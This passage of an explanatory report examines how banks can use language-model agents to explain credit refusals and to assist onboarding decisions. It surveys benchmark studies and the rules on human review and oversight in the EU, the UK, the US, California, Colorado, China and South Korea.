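| Network model of transactions | 0.46 | 0.71 | 0.56 | | |
| Language model alone | 0.31 | 0.60 | 0.41 | 0.62 | 0.39 |
| With evidence bundle | 0.49 | 0.73 | 0.59 | 0.96 | 0.57 |
| With bundle and changed facts | 0.53 | 0.75 | 0.62 | 0.98 | 0.76 |

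The evidence bundle raised F1 by 0.18, and the changed-fact checks added another 0.03. The checks had a larger effect on the explanations, raising the removal-test score from 0.57 to 0.76. Errors in figures and dates fell from 11% for the model alone to 6% with the bundle and 3% with the full method. The full method still failed the removal test in about a quarter of cases, and nearly half of its escalations were false alarms.

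The results are promising but hard to rely on. Torres and colleagues do not name the language models, give error ranges or state which dataset produced the table. When tested alone, the language model had no bundle to cite, so its low citation score was almost guaranteed. The full system also had an advantage on the removal test, because it had already screened its explanations with similar checks. The share of alerts for which the system found a change that reversed the verdict rose from 0.41 to 0.58. However, the separate validator decides whether the verdict has reversed, so this measure may partly reflect how well the language model predicts the validator's decisions.

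A bank could adopt the procedure without trusting the scores. It would have to pay for several model runs per alert, and Torres and colleagues suggest using the full process only for the riskiest or least clear alerts.

### Letting a scorecard decide and the model write

The alternative is for the lender to use a scorecard or a set of written rules, rather than the language model, to make the decision. Software then identifies which factors mattered, and the model explains them in a letter. The lender can establish what produced the decision by recomputing it.

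In *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools in Credit Risk*, Geng, Liu and colleagues (2026) fitted a logistic regression and a boosted-tree model to 39,239 LendingClub loans, using 24 facts about each loan. For 500 borrowers, they ranked the facts by their contribution to each model's prediction. They then asked GPT-4-turbo, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash to return the ranking.

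When the prompt contained the ranking, the three models made one mistake in 3,000 outputs. Claude changed "2 Years" to "2 Months" in "Number of Delinquencies in Past 2 Years". But this was a copying exercise, so it is weak evidence about how accurately the models would write a full letter.

When the prompt contained only the borrower's details and the predicted risk, the language models named, on average, between 6% and 23% of the four most important facts. Picking four of the 24 facts at random would average about 17%. Two worked examples raised the best average to 52%, for GPT-4-turbo explaining the logistic regression, but no language model exceeded 38% on the boosted trees. The language models named facts that usually matter in lending, but these were often not the ones that mattered to the risk model they were explaining. Newer language models may guess better, but a lender doesn't need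 to rely on their guesses.

Ranking the factors with software also involves a choice. One common method, the Shapley value, replaces the applicant's facts one at a time with those of a reference applicant and averages each fact's effect over every possible order. Shanklin and colleagues show how this can mislead. For example, a short credit history and heavy use of available credit might together raise the log-odds of default by 4, though neither has any effect alone, while a past delinquency adds 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5.

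The method splits the joint effect equally, so the four factors score 2, 2, 3 and 2.5. A letter with room for two reasons would name the two highest-scoring factors, the delinquency and the inquiries. But correcting the credit-use figure alone would remove the full 4, more than correcting either factor in the letter. If that figure were reported wrongly, the applicant would have no reason to check it, because the letter doesn't mention it.

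Ranking factors by the effect of changing each one alone fails in a different case, when either of two bad facts is enough to trigger the same penalty. Correcting just one then changes nothing, so both score zero. Regulation B does not settle which method is right, but Shanklin and colleagues argue for comparing the applicant with someone who only just qualified, because the letter should explain why this applicant fell short.

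Written rules avoid the ranking problem, but a letter explaining a refusal can still leave out a rule that matters. In *Right Reason, Wrong Advice*, Arunkumar V (2026) gave 20 language models the rules, a request and its refusal, and asked them to explain the refusal. The seven rule systems came from computer access control and US benefits, so none concerned credit. In one case, a family applying for public housing had too many assets and also owned a suitable home, either of which was enough to bar them. Gemma-4-12B mentioned only the assets, so a family that acted on its explanation would be refused again.

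Arunkumar V counted an explanation as useful if changing the facts it cited could reverse the refusal. In cases with several reasons for refusal, five leading commercial models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, met that standard 92–99% of the time, while open models with 8 to 21 billion parameters met it 23–70% of the time. The commercial models' average fell to 84% in cases with four or more independent reasons.

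Checking whether the stated reasons are correct does not show whether they are useful. Three AI judges gave 84–89% of the explanations a high mark for correctness, and these marks barely separated the useful explanations from the rest. GPT-6 Luna separated them very well when asked whether acting on the explanation would work. A lender that uses an AI model to check its letters should therefore ask the model that question.

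The best remedy was to compute every reason with software and put the full list in the prompt. Three small models then gave useful explanations 95% of the time, compared with 25–34% when they were given only the rules and had to say what the person should change. A lender using this method must still choose the principal reasons, and Regulation B does not require it to promise that fixing them will lead to approval.

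A decision that can be recomputed can still be wrong. If an agent reads the documents and gives the scorecard a debt ratio of 48% when the correct figure is 36%, "debt ratio too high" accurately explains the refusal but is wrong about the applicant. Changing the ratio and rerunning the scorecard would confirm the reason without revealing the mistake. A letter that also gives the $2,400 and lists the car loan would let the applicant find the mistake.

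## When must a human take part in a credit decision?

In most places a lender may let an agent refuse a loan, but the applicant can often ask a person to review the case afterwards. The EU comes closest to requiring a human decision. In the US, no general federal rule requires a person to take part, although rules in California and Colorado start to apply on 1 January 2027. Nearly all these laws protect individuals, so they would usually cover a baker's car loan but not a loan to the bakery company.

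### Deciding, overseeing and reviewing

"Human in the loop" can refer to three different duties. Suppose an agent has concluded that the bank should refuse an applicant whose file wrongly includes $600 a month for a car loan repaid last year.

If the law requires a human to decide, an underwriter has to consider the file before the refusal goes out and might notice the old car loan. If the law requires human oversight, a trained person must be able to understand the agent, override it and switch it off, but that person may never open this file. If the law only gives applicants a right to a review, the agent can send the refusal itself, and nobody looks at the file unless the applicant complains.

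If a lender refuses 3,000 of 10,000 applications a year and 5% of those applicants ask for a review, people read 150 files, compared with 10,000 if they had to read every application. The other 2,850 refusals stand without anyone checking them, including any based on a mistake the applicant never heard about.

### The EU's default rule

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. One example in the regulation's preamble is the automatic refusal of an online credit application. Although the article is worded as a right, the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) treats it as a prohibition, so a lender can violate it even if no applicant objects.

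Article 22 requires a human to make the decision by default, with three exceptions. A lender may automate the decision if this is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the applicant, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the applicant explicitly consents. A lender relying on contract or consent must at least let the applicant obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

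The contract exception is narrow. Under guidelines that the EU's data protection authorities adopted in 2018, automation is necessary for a contract only if no less intrusive method would work. A lender offering small online loans within seconds has a plausible case. A bank that employs underwriters and takes two weeks over each loan would find it harder to justify not having one of them make the decision.

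### When a score is the decision

Lenders often buy scores from credit bureaus, so it can be unclear whether the lender or the bureau makes the credit decision. The leading case is the CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called *SCHUFA* after the German credit bureau involved. A lender refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA to tell her what data it held about her and to erase entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA disclosed her score and outlined how it calculated scores, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also said that its customers, not SCHUFA, made the actual decisions.

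The CJEU applied the three conditions in Article 22. It read "decision" broadly enough to include calculating the probability that someone will repay. SCHUFA calculated that probability automatically, which met the second condition. The third, a significant effect on the person, depended on what banks did with the score. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score led a bank to refuse a consumer's loan application "in almost all cases". The CJEU therefore held that the score is itself an automated decision when the lender "draws strongly" on it.

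The court also worried about a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain its score, and the bank could not explain the score because it generally did not know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

According to an analysis in Verfassungsblog (2023), the ruling depends on the factual finding about refusals. A score that a bank weighs alongside payslips, savings and a conversation with the applicant might not be a decision, even if the bureau calculates it the same way.

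### A recommendation that staff nearly always accept

If an underwriter accepts almost all of the refusals an agent recommends, the bank could fall under Article 22 in two ways, even though a human seems to make the decision.

An underwriter's involvement may not take a credit decision outside Article 22, for two reasons. First, under the 2018 guidelines, a decision is still solely automated if a person routinely applies the machine's result without actually influencing it. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data. Second, by the reasoning in SCHUFA, the agent's recommendation may itself be the decision. If so, an underwriter's signature afterwards would make no difference, because the agent had already produced the decision automatically.

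The SCHUFA argument is weaker for an agent that the bank runs itself. The court was concerned about a gap in protection because the bureau and the lender were separate organisations, whereas a bank can be made to explain its own agent. The argument fits better if an outside vendor runs the agent and sends the bank only a recommendation. The CJEU has not yet settled how the argument applies to a language-model agent.

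To see how much its staff rely on an agent, a bank should check separately how often they overturn its recommended refusals. Suppose an agent recommends refusing 200 of 1,000 applications, and the underwriters change 20 of its 1,000 recommendations, accepting 98% overall. If all 20 changes turned approvals into refusals, the underwriters accepted every recommended refusal, which closely resembles the SCHUFA case. If all 20 turned refusals into approvals, they overturned one recommended refusal in ten. The court set no threshold, but the bank would have a much better case in the second situation.

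Underwriters who accept 100% of the agent's recommendations are not necessarily deferring to it. They may read every file and agree because the agent is right. To show this, a bank could have them decide a sample of files before they see the recommendation, and keep their notes. Without such evidence, it is safer to treat the refusals as automated, rely on one of the exceptions and offer a proper review. There is also experimental evidence on the separate question of whether reviewers catch an agent's mistakes.

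### A right to review for EU consumers

Article 22 leaves out decisions in which a human plays a real part, but the EU's new consumer credit rules cover many of them. Article 18 of *Directive (EU) 2023/2225* (2023) gives applicants a right to human intervention whenever the creditworthiness assessment "involves" automated processing of personal data. If an agent helped to assess the file, the applicant has this right even when an underwriter makes the final decision.

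According to Mondaq's *Consumer Credit Directive II*, applicants can ask for a clear explanation of the assessment, give their point of view, and request a review of the assessment and the lending decision. The lender must tell them about this right. The applicant with the old car loan could therefore point out the error and ask the bank to reconsider, though the bank could still refuse.

The directive covers most consumer loans up to €100,000. It excludes mortgages and business loans, so it would not cover a loan to the bakery, but it could cover a loan to one of the owners for a kitchen at home.

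EU countries had until 20 November 2025 to write the directive into national law and had to apply it from 20 November 2026. A lender also needs to check the national law itself. If a country is late, an applicant generally can't enforce the directive directly against a private lender, although national courts must interpret existing law in line with it as far as they can. Article 22 of the GDPR applies in the meantime, because a regulation takes effect without national law.

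### Oversight under the AI Act

Annex III of the EU's AI Act classifies systems that assess individuals' creditworthiness or set their credit scores as high-risk, except those used to detect financial fraud. The Act exempts systems that only do preparatory or narrow procedural work, unless they profile people. The GDPR defines profiling as automated processing that evaluates aspects of a person, such as their economic situation. An agent that reads an applicant's bank statements and assesses whether they can afford a loan probably fits that definition, even if an underwriter makes the final decision.

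Article 14 requires the provider, the company that develops the system or has it developed, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. They must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They also need to be aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when they should question it.

Article 26 sets out the duties of the deployer, the organisation using the system. As a deployer, a bank must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also follow the provider's instructions and monitor how the system performs.

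A bank can have both sets of duties. If it sets up a general-purpose model to assess loan applicants, the Act can treat the bank as the provider of a high-risk system. The bank would then be responsible for the design as well as the staffing, even though another company trained the model.

Neither article requires a person to decide each application. A bank with an excellent oversight team could still break Article 22 of the GDPR if its agent refused applicants alone and no exception applied. Having an underwriter decide every case does not satisfy the AI Act if that underwriter has no training and can't tell what the agent is bad at.

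The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments adopted in 2026, moved the start date of the duties for these systems to 2 December 2027. Systems in use before then are covered only if their design later changes significantly. Providers often replace the underlying model, which might well count as such a change.

### The United Kingdom's looser rule

The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR, which covered automated decisions, with Articles 22A to 22D. The new articles took effect on 5 February 2026 and do not apply to earlier decisions (Erskine-Fox, *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*). The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, describes the change as a move from "a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards" (quoted in Inside Privacy, *UK ICO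 Consults on Draft Automated Decision-Making Guidance*).

A UK lender may therefore let an agent refuse an ordinary loan application by itself, whereas the law previously required, in effect, a human decision. The lender must tell the applicant about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result.

According to Slaughter and May's *New ICO guidance on ADM*, the rules have been relaxed for decisions that use no special category data, which includes information about health, religion and trade union membership. A lender that uses such data still needs the applicant's explicit consent or has to meet a narrow legal test.

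This distinction is harder to apply to agents than to scorecards. A scorecard uses only the variables its designers chose, so a lender can leave out health and religion. An agent that reads a year of bank statements may find payments to a clinic, a mosque or a union. If such a payment influences a refusal, the stricter rule could apply even if nobody at the bank intended it. Article 22 of the EU GDPR has a similar restriction. A lender can reduce the risk by removing these transactions before the agent reads the file, although a filter will miss some.

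The new safeguards depend on whether a decision is solely automated, meaning that there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The lender must also consider how far the decision was reached by profiling. Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment* explains that, in recruitment, a person must be able to influence the decision before it takes effect and have the authority to change the outcome. Under the same approach, an underwriter who approves refusals in bulk would not count as meaningful human involvement. A review after the refusal has gone out is one of the required safeguards, but it doesn't change whether the original decision was solely automated.

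The ICO published draft guidance on the new articles on 31 March 2026. The consultation ran until 29 May, and Hogan Lovells expected the final version in the summer. The ICO is keeping the previous version available until the new one is final (*Automated decision-making, including profiling*, 2026). Its *ADM impact assessment* (May 2026) refers to evidence that organisations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently. A lender can use the draft to plan its process, but the wording of the Act is the safer authority.

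### No general federal duty in the United States

US federal law entitles a refused applicant to the reasons for the refusal, but not to a human review. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B allow the lender to decide with a scoring system alone. The Fair Credit Reporting Act lets applicants dispute errors in their credit reports, but the reporting agency investigates the dispute, and the lender has no duty to reconsider its decision.

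A narrower rule requires a human to decide some applications for home loans that private lenders make and the Federal Housing Administration (FHA) insures. The FHA runs an automated scorecard that marks each application "accept" or "refer". Its handbook requires an underwriter to assess the "refer" cases manually, and a lender may not refuse an FHA borrower on the scorecard's result alone.

### California: an opt-out or an appeal

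California's new regulations on automated decision-making technology (ADMT), which come under the California Consumer Privacy Act, take effect on 1 January 2027. They apply to the "provision or denial" of financial and lending services, among other things. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, explains that a system is covered only if the business uses its output to make a significant decision without human involvement. For a review to count as human involvement, the reviewer must understand what the output means and how to use it, examine it alongside the other relevant evidence, and have the power to decide differently.

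A lender whose agent only makes recommendations can avoid being covered by the regulations if its underwriters meet all three conditions. Otherwise, it generally has to let consumers opt out of the automated decision. It doesn't have to offer the opt-out if consumers can appeal to a human reviewer, who must have the authority to overturn the decision (DLA Piper, 2026).

Many consumer loans fall outside the regulations because the privacy act exempts personal information covered by the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, the federal law on financial privacy. It also exempts much of the credit report use covered by the Fair Credit Reporting Act. The Gramm-Leach-Bliley exemption applies to certain data rather than to whole companies, so a bank can still be subject to the privacy act for its other data.

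The Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act protects people who obtain financial products for personal, family or household purposes. The exemption therefore covers the personal details of someone borrowing for a holiday, but may not cover those of a Californian baker who trades under their own name and applies for a business loan. The baker could then have a right to an appeal that the holiday borrower lacks. If the loan is to a company, it is less clear that the lender is making a decision about a consumer.

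### Colorado: a review even when a human decided

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* has no general exemption for banks and lists financial and lending services among the decisions it covers. According to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Colorado Publishes Draft ADMT Regulations* (2026), the law also applies to data sets that California exempts. Governor Jared Polis signed it on 14 May 2026, and it replaced an earlier AI law that never took effect.

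Colorado's law applies when an automated output "materially influences" a decision, meaning that the output is more than a minor factor and affects the outcome. The law does not cover an agent that only summarises the file for an underwriter, but it probably covers one that recommends a refusal, even if the underwriter has full authority and reads everything. A lender can therefore fall outside California's rules because an underwriter is involved, yet still be covered by Colorado's.

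A person who receives an adverse outcome, such as a refusal or materially worse terms, can ask for "meaningful human review". The reviewer must be trained for the task and have the authority to change the decision. They must consider the available relevant primary evidence and may not default to the system's output. They also need enough information to understand the output's purpose, its limits and the main factors behind it. However, the lender has to provide this review only "to the extent commercially reasonable".

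The attorney general must adopt detailed rules by 1 January 2027. The first draft, the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), came out on 11 August. It calls for an independent reviewer who did not make the original decision, where feasible, and would forbid using automated decision-making technology to assist with the review. The lender would have to answer within 45 days and, where possible, suspend the adverse outcome until then. Whether a review is commercially reasonable would depend on factors such as the harm to the applicant, the cost of the review and the size of the lender. The lender would have to prove that a review is unreasonable.

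The draft is less demanding in one of its own examples. A shop's automated system refuses a customer a store credit card, and the customer asks for a review. The reviewer confirms that the system worked properly and that the customer's credit score was below the threshold. The draft requires nothing more, so the reviewer does not have to consider whether this customer could repay.

An applicant who corrects their data can also ask the lender to run the decision process again. That might not be enough for the applicant with the old car loan, since the agent's assessment may really be based on the short time in the job. That applicant would do better to ask for the human review as well.

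A revised draft followed on 6 October. It addresses the problem of staff who nearly always agree with the machine. The draft presumes that an output influenced a decision if it concerned the individual, the decision-maker reviewed it and it was consistent with the outcome, according to *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026), written for the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby. The lender can rebut this presumption, for instance by showing that the decision-maker independently reviewed substantial information.

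Crenshaw objects that this confuses correlation with causation. The presumption also covers a trained underwriter who independently reaches the same conclusion as the tool, so it applies more often as the tool becomes more accurate. This is a fair point about evidence, and it applies equally to acceptance rates under SCHUFA. But a lender whose underwriters work independently can prove it, and one that fails to prove it has to give notices and offer reviews but can keep using the agent.

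The attorney general held a hearing on the rules on 26 October. In May, Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) warned that a legal challenge by the AI company xAI might delay the law, but on 20 November Zweifel-Keegan still gave its start date as 1 January. According to Crenshaw, the state has said it will focus at first on "egregious and intentional violations". Only the attorney general can enforce the law, and lenders will usually have 60 days to fix a violation that can be fixed.

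### China and South Korea

Article 24 of China's Personal Information Protection Law, in force since 1 November 2021, lets people reject a decision made solely by automated means if it significantly affects their rights and interests. They can also demand an explanation. A bank can still start with an automated decision, but a person must take over if the applicant rejects it.

Chinese banks that lend online must also set up manual review as a necessary supplement to automatic approval by risk models, and define what triggers it. These rules, which the banking regulator issued in July 2020, cover working-capital loans to businesses as well as personal loans. Each bank chooses its own triggers, so a particular applicant may not meet any of them.

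South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, is closer to the EU's AI Act. It lists loan screening as a "high-impact" use and requires human management and supervision of such systems. The duty applies to businesses that develop AI or offer products and services based on it, so a bank that buys a tool for its own staff may need advice on whether it is covered. Korean data protection law also lets people refuse some fully automated decisions, but not where the processing is based on consent or a contract, as it is for most loans.

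### The rules in one table

The dates are those on which each rule began or will begin to apply.

| Jurisdiction and rule | Trigger | Duty | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU: GDPR, Article 22 | Solely automated decision with a significant effect on an individual | Human decides; under the contract and consent exceptions, human reviews on request | 25 May 2018 |
| EU: Consumer Credit Directive | Automated processing in assessing a consumer's creditworthiness | Human reviews on request | 20 November 2026, through national law |
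| EU: AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | AI system that assesses an individual's creditworthiness | Human oversees and can override or stop the system | 2 December 2027 |
| UK: UK GDPR, Articles 22A–22D | Significant decision without meaningful human involvement | Human reviews on request; stricter limits for special category data | 5 February 2026 |
| US: federal law | Refusal of credit | No general duty; human decides FHA "refer" cases | Already in force |
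| California: ADMT regulations | Lending decision without human involvement, using data that is not exempt | Human hears an appeal, or the lender offers an opt-out | 1 January 2027 |
| Colorado: SB 26-189 | Automated output that materially influences an adverse lending decision | Human reviews on request, if commercially reasonable | 1 January 2027 |
| China: Personal Information Protection Law, Article 24 | Solely automated decision with a significant effect on an individual | Human decides if the person rejects the automated decision | 1 November 2021 |
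| China: rules on banks' internet loans | Online loan that meets the bank's own triggers | Human reviews | July 2020 |
| South Korea: AI Basic Act | AI used for loan screening | Human oversees | 22 January 2026 |

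## When must a human take part in an onboarding decision?

From 10 July 2027, a bank in the EU that uses AI in onboarding must have a person take part when it accepts or refuses a customer, and when it makes its checks on a customer stricter or lighter. US federal rules do not require this. Neither the EU nor the US requires a person to close a false name alert.

### Why onboarding differs from credit

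A bank has less freedom in choosing account holders than a lender usually has in choosing borrowers. If the bank cannot establish who owns the bakery, EU law forbids it to accept the bakery as a customer and requires it to consider reporting the bakery to the financial intelligence unit, the national office that receives reports of suspicious activity. The bank must report any suspicion of money laundering, whatever the amount.

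A refused borrower can often learn the reasons for the refusal, but a bank that has reported a customer to the authorities must keep the report secret. Disclosure could compromise an investigation or damage the reputation of someone who has done nothing wrong.

Sanctions law also imposes strict liability, so the US Treasury's sanctions office can fine a bank for dealing with a listed person even if the bank had no reason to know who that person was. A careful review is not a defence, but it may reduce the fine, because the office considers the quality of the bank's controls when setting it.

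All this gives the bank reasons to refuse when in doubt, while the customer may never learn enough to correct a mistake. The applicant with the repaid car loan could point to the wrong figure, but a baker whom the bank has confused with somebody else may not know about the mistake. Catching it therefore depends more on the bank's own review.

### Article 76 of the EU regulation

Article 76(5) of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1624* (2024) lets banks, payment firms and other covered businesses make decisions that result from automated processes or "processes involving AI systems", subject to three conditions.

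The system may process only data that the bank obtained through customer due diligence, meaning its checks on identity, ownership, sanctions, the purpose of the account and later transactions. An agent reviewing the bakery's account probably could not use a credit report that the bank pulled only for the loan. A separate paragraph bans the commercial use of personal data that the bank processes under the regulation, so the loan agent could not use the account file to set the interest rate. The bank therefore risks breaking both rules if it gives one agent both the loan file and the account file.

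The second condition requires "meaningful human intervention" in any decision to accept, refuse or keep a customer, to carry out or refuse a one-off transaction, or to increase or decrease due diligence, so that a person makes sure the decision is accurate and appropriate.

Finally, the customer may obtain an explanation of the decision and challenge it, except in relation to a suspicion report.

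Article 76's requirement for human involvement is broader than that of Article 22 of the GDPR, which covers only solely automated decisions with a significant effect on an individual. Article 76 applies whenever the process involves AI, so a bank cannot avoid it by having an analyst sign the agent's recommendation. It covers acceptances as well as refusals, and it refers to "customers", which includes companies. The bakery's file contains its owners' identity documents, so it is safer to assume that the article applies, even though a bank could argue that the heading, "Processing of personal data", excludes companies because they have no personal data.

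The article does not settle when a person must intervene, but the more natural reading is that a person takes part in every decision on the list. The condition covers "any decision", and the customer's right to challenge is a separate condition, which would add little if a person became involved only after a challenge. A bank might argue that review on request is enough, as it is under some of the exceptions in Article 22, but that reading fits the wording badly. If a person must take part in every decision, a bank could not let an agent open even clean, low-risk accounts alone, and JPMorgan's goal of onboarding clients in under a minute would be very hard to meet in the EU.

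Tozsa (2025), in slides on the new rules, describes AI-based compliance as legal but notes that there is little guidance on it. The regulation leaves the GDPR in place. Nonnemann explains in *How the EU's new AML regulation will change personal data processing* that it supplements the GDPR's rules on automated processing. Individual customers therefore have only the GDPR's protection until July 2027, and the protection of both laws from then on.

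Other articles bar a bank from outsourcing the decision to accept a customer, the assignment of the customer's risk profile or the approval of the criteria for detecting suspicious activity. The bank may outsource reports of such activity only to another covered business in its own group and country. A vendor's agent can still gather evidence and make recommendations, but the bank must be able to show its supervisor that it understands the reasoning behind the vendor's work.

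Suspicion reports also pass through a named person, a compliance officer appointed by the bank's management. The officer is responsible for reporting and sends each report to the financial intelligence unit. No equivalent rule covers alerts that end without a report, so if an agent wrongly closes a monitoring alert, the officer may never see the case.

### Standards from the EU's new authority

The Anti-Money Laundering Authority (AMLA), the EU's new supervisor in Frankfurt, is writing the detailed rules. On 1 October 2026, AMLA announced that it had finished three sets of technical standards, including one on customer due diligence, and sent them to the European Commission for adoption. The standards would apply six months after entering into force, so they would need to enter into force by about 10 January 2027 to apply from the same day as the regulation.

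The due diligence standards cover what a bank must collect and verify, including remote identity checks and screening for politically exposed persons. In the February consultation draft, AMLA's *Article 30 Screening requirements* (2026) let banks screen customers with automated tools, either alone or combined with manual checks. AMLA revised the draft after 325 responses, according to its *Draft Regulatory Technical Standards under Article 28(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1624* (2026), and the Commission can still change it. Screening is the search that raises an alert, so permission to automate it does not remove the human from the decision about the customer.

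AMLA must also issue guidelines on outsourcing by 10 July 2027. These may help settle when a bank that buys an agent is outsourcing a task rather than only using software.

### What the bank may tell the customer

Under Article 73, a bank may not tell a customer that it has reported or will report them, or that a money-laundering analysis is or might be under way. It can share this information with supervisors and the police, and under certain conditions within its own group.

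This ban is hard to reconcile with the right to an explanation. Suppose a bank refuses 100 applicants and reports 30 of them. If it gives reasons to the other 70 but not to the 30, the 30 may be able to infer that they were reported. The bank needs explanations that are true for both groups, such as "we could not complete the required checks".

The exception could be read as removing those 30 applicants' right to any explanation of the refusal, or as only letting the bank leave the report out of the explanation. The second reading better protects both the customers and the secrecy of the reports.

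An agent can break the ban in ways a scorecard cannot. If it has read the alert and also answers the bakery's emails, it may mention the alert when the owners ask about a delay. Even a request for documents can reveal too much. When a bank cannot identify a company's owners, it normally verifies the senior managers instead. The European Union's regulation prohibits this if the check might alert the customer to the bank's doubts about ownership. An agent instructed to chase every missing document would get this wrong. A bank can reduce the risk by keeping alerts away from any agent that writes to customers and having a person approve further questions once there is a suspicion.

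### What US rules leave to automation

The US customer identification rule requires a bank to collect a name, an address, an identification number and, for individuals, a date of birth. The bank must use documents, databases or both to verify the customer's identity well enough to form a "reasonable belief" that it knows who the customer is. For a company, the due diligence rule also requires the bank to identify and verify each person who owns at least 25% of it and one person who controls it. Both rules require written procedures, but neither requires a person to make the decision. If the bank's procedures allowed it, an agent could accept or refuse the bakery without human review.

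A US bank generally has to file a suspicious activity report on transactions of $5,000 or more if it knows, suspects or has reason to suspect that they involve certain crimes. It normally has 30 days to file after detecting the facts. The regulation places this duty on the bank but does not specify who must make the decision. The federal examiners' manual treats filing as a subjective judgement and assumes that an officer or a committee makes it. A bank that let an agent file alone would not break an express ban, but it would have to defend an arrangement that examiners do not expect. US law also forbids the bank from revealing a report to anyone involved in the transaction.

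The Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the Treasury bureau responsible for anti-money-laundering rules, proposed new requirements for banks' compliance programmes on 7 April 2026. The proposal encourages the use of AI. Banks could use AI and other advanced tools to help show that their programmes are effective (Paul, Weiss' *FinCEN Proposes Program Rule to Fundamentally Reform BSA/AML Compliance*). FinCEN's director would also consider a bank's use of AI when deciding whether to take significant enforcement action (Mondaq's *FinCEN Issues Proposed Rule Revising the AML Program Requirements for Financial Institutions*). FinCEN wants banks to move resources from lower to higher risks, and to stop examiners from substituting their own judgement for a bank's reasonable programme design.

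None of this gives an agent the authority to decide, and the bank would remain responsible for the result. Morrison Foerster (2026) point out that the bank would still need a compliance officer based in the US, independent testing and staff training. The comment period on the proposed rule closed on 9 June, and BDO (2026) still listed it as a proposal in August. FinCEN plans to give banks 12 months after issuing the final rule, so even a rule issued in December 2026 would not take effect until December 2027. The due diligence rule may also change. *The End of the Onboarding Snapshot* (Díaz Santos, 2026), a November article from the monitoring vendor ThetaRay, refers to a separate FinCEN proposal that would make due diligence checks more continuous.

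### International standards

The Financial Action Task Force, whose standards most national money-laundering laws follow, requires senior management to approve a relationship with a foreign politically exposed person, a common case in which a human must make the decision. For ordinary customers, its recommendations do not divide the work between people and machines.

The Wolfsberg Group, an association of large international banks, publishes voluntary standards. The group lists three main themes in its 2025 statement on monitoring: validating the new system during the transition, balancing the risk of model errors against the risk of missed crime, and explaining what the system covers. The group's *Resources* describes a growing focus on moving "responsibly from generative to agentic AI", but as of April 2026 it listed no separate standard for agents.

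In August 2024, the Hong Kong Monetary Authority told banks to keep a human in the loop during the early stages of using generative AI with customers. In November 2025, Singapore's central bank proposed guidelines on AI risk that explicitly included agents and called for human oversight. Both documents deal with AI across a bank's business, so neither lists the onboarding decisions that need a person.

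### Three decisions

The table shows where EU-wide and US federal rules require a person.

| Decision | EU until 9 July 2027 | EU from 10 July 2027 | US |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close a name alert as a false match | No | Not for the alert, but yes for accepting the customer | No |
| Refuse a merchant for suspected fraud | Only if the merchant is an individual, with exceptions | Yes | No |
| Move a customer to enhanced checks | Usually no | Yes | No |

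An agent closes the baker's name alert as a false match because the birth dates are twenty years apart. Article 76 does not list closing an alert among the decisions that need a human. If the alert comes up during onboarding, a person must still take part in the decision to accept the bakery, and can hardly judge whether that decision is accurate without seeing the alert and the reason for closing it. Banks also screen existing customers again when the lists change, and an agent could close those alerts alone. The bank is still liable if the agent clears a listed person, as the models in Huyut's test sometimes did, so it may want a human check even where no rule requires one.

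A payment firm's agent finds that a new online florist shares a phone number and a bank account with a shop that took payments and never delivered, so it recommends refusal. From July 2027 a person must take part in that decision, and the florist can ask for an explanation and challenge it, subject to the limits on revealing a suspicion report. The firm might argue that it refused the florist to avoid refund claims, a commercial reason unrelated to laundering. That argument looks weak, because Article 76 covers any refusal of a business relationship, and money taken for goods that never arrive is the proceeds of crime. The AI Act is unlikely to help the florist, because the Act's credit-scoring category excludes fraud detection.

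Until then, the florist can rely on Article 22 of the GDPR only if they trade as an individual rather than through a company. Penalties for ignoring Article 22 can be large. Meelo's *Automated decisions in KYC* (2026), a vendor article, reports that the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €825 million in August for deactivating drivers' accounts without real human intervention.

Suppose a bakery's cash deposits triple, and an agent proposes monitoring the account more closely and asking where the money comes from. EU law requires enhanced checks when the risk is higher, so the bank cannot ignore the change. At present, a request for more documents is probably not serious enough to trigger Article 22 of the GDPR. From July 2027, a person must take part in the decision, whether the agent proposes enhanced or lighter checks.

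This could take a lot of work. If a bank has 200,000 customers and its system changes the level of checks for 1% of them each month, people must consider 2,000 changes. At ten minutes each, that is 333 hours a month, or the work of about two full-time analysts. In the US, the bank could let the agent make all these changes alone.

### When the refusal is wrong

If one bank wrongly refuses an applicant, another bank that uses similar software may do the same. Human involvement does not guarantee a correct decision, so the rules on wrongful refusal also matter.

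EU law gives consumers who live legally in the EU a right to a basic payment account. A bank must refuse to open the account if doing so would breach the money-laundering rules, but it generally has to give the reason in writing unless disclosure would conflict with those rules or with national security. The right does not cover the bakery company, although some countries, including France, give businesses a right to an account.

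The 2024 regulation gives businesses some indirect protection. A bank must base the extent of its checks on an individual analysis of each customer's risk, and it must keep a record of each refusal and the reason for it. Supervisors can use those records to look for "de-risking", which means turning away whole groups of customers to avoid assessing them. By 10 July 2027, AMLA and the European Banking Authority must issue guidelines on the customers this practice affects most.

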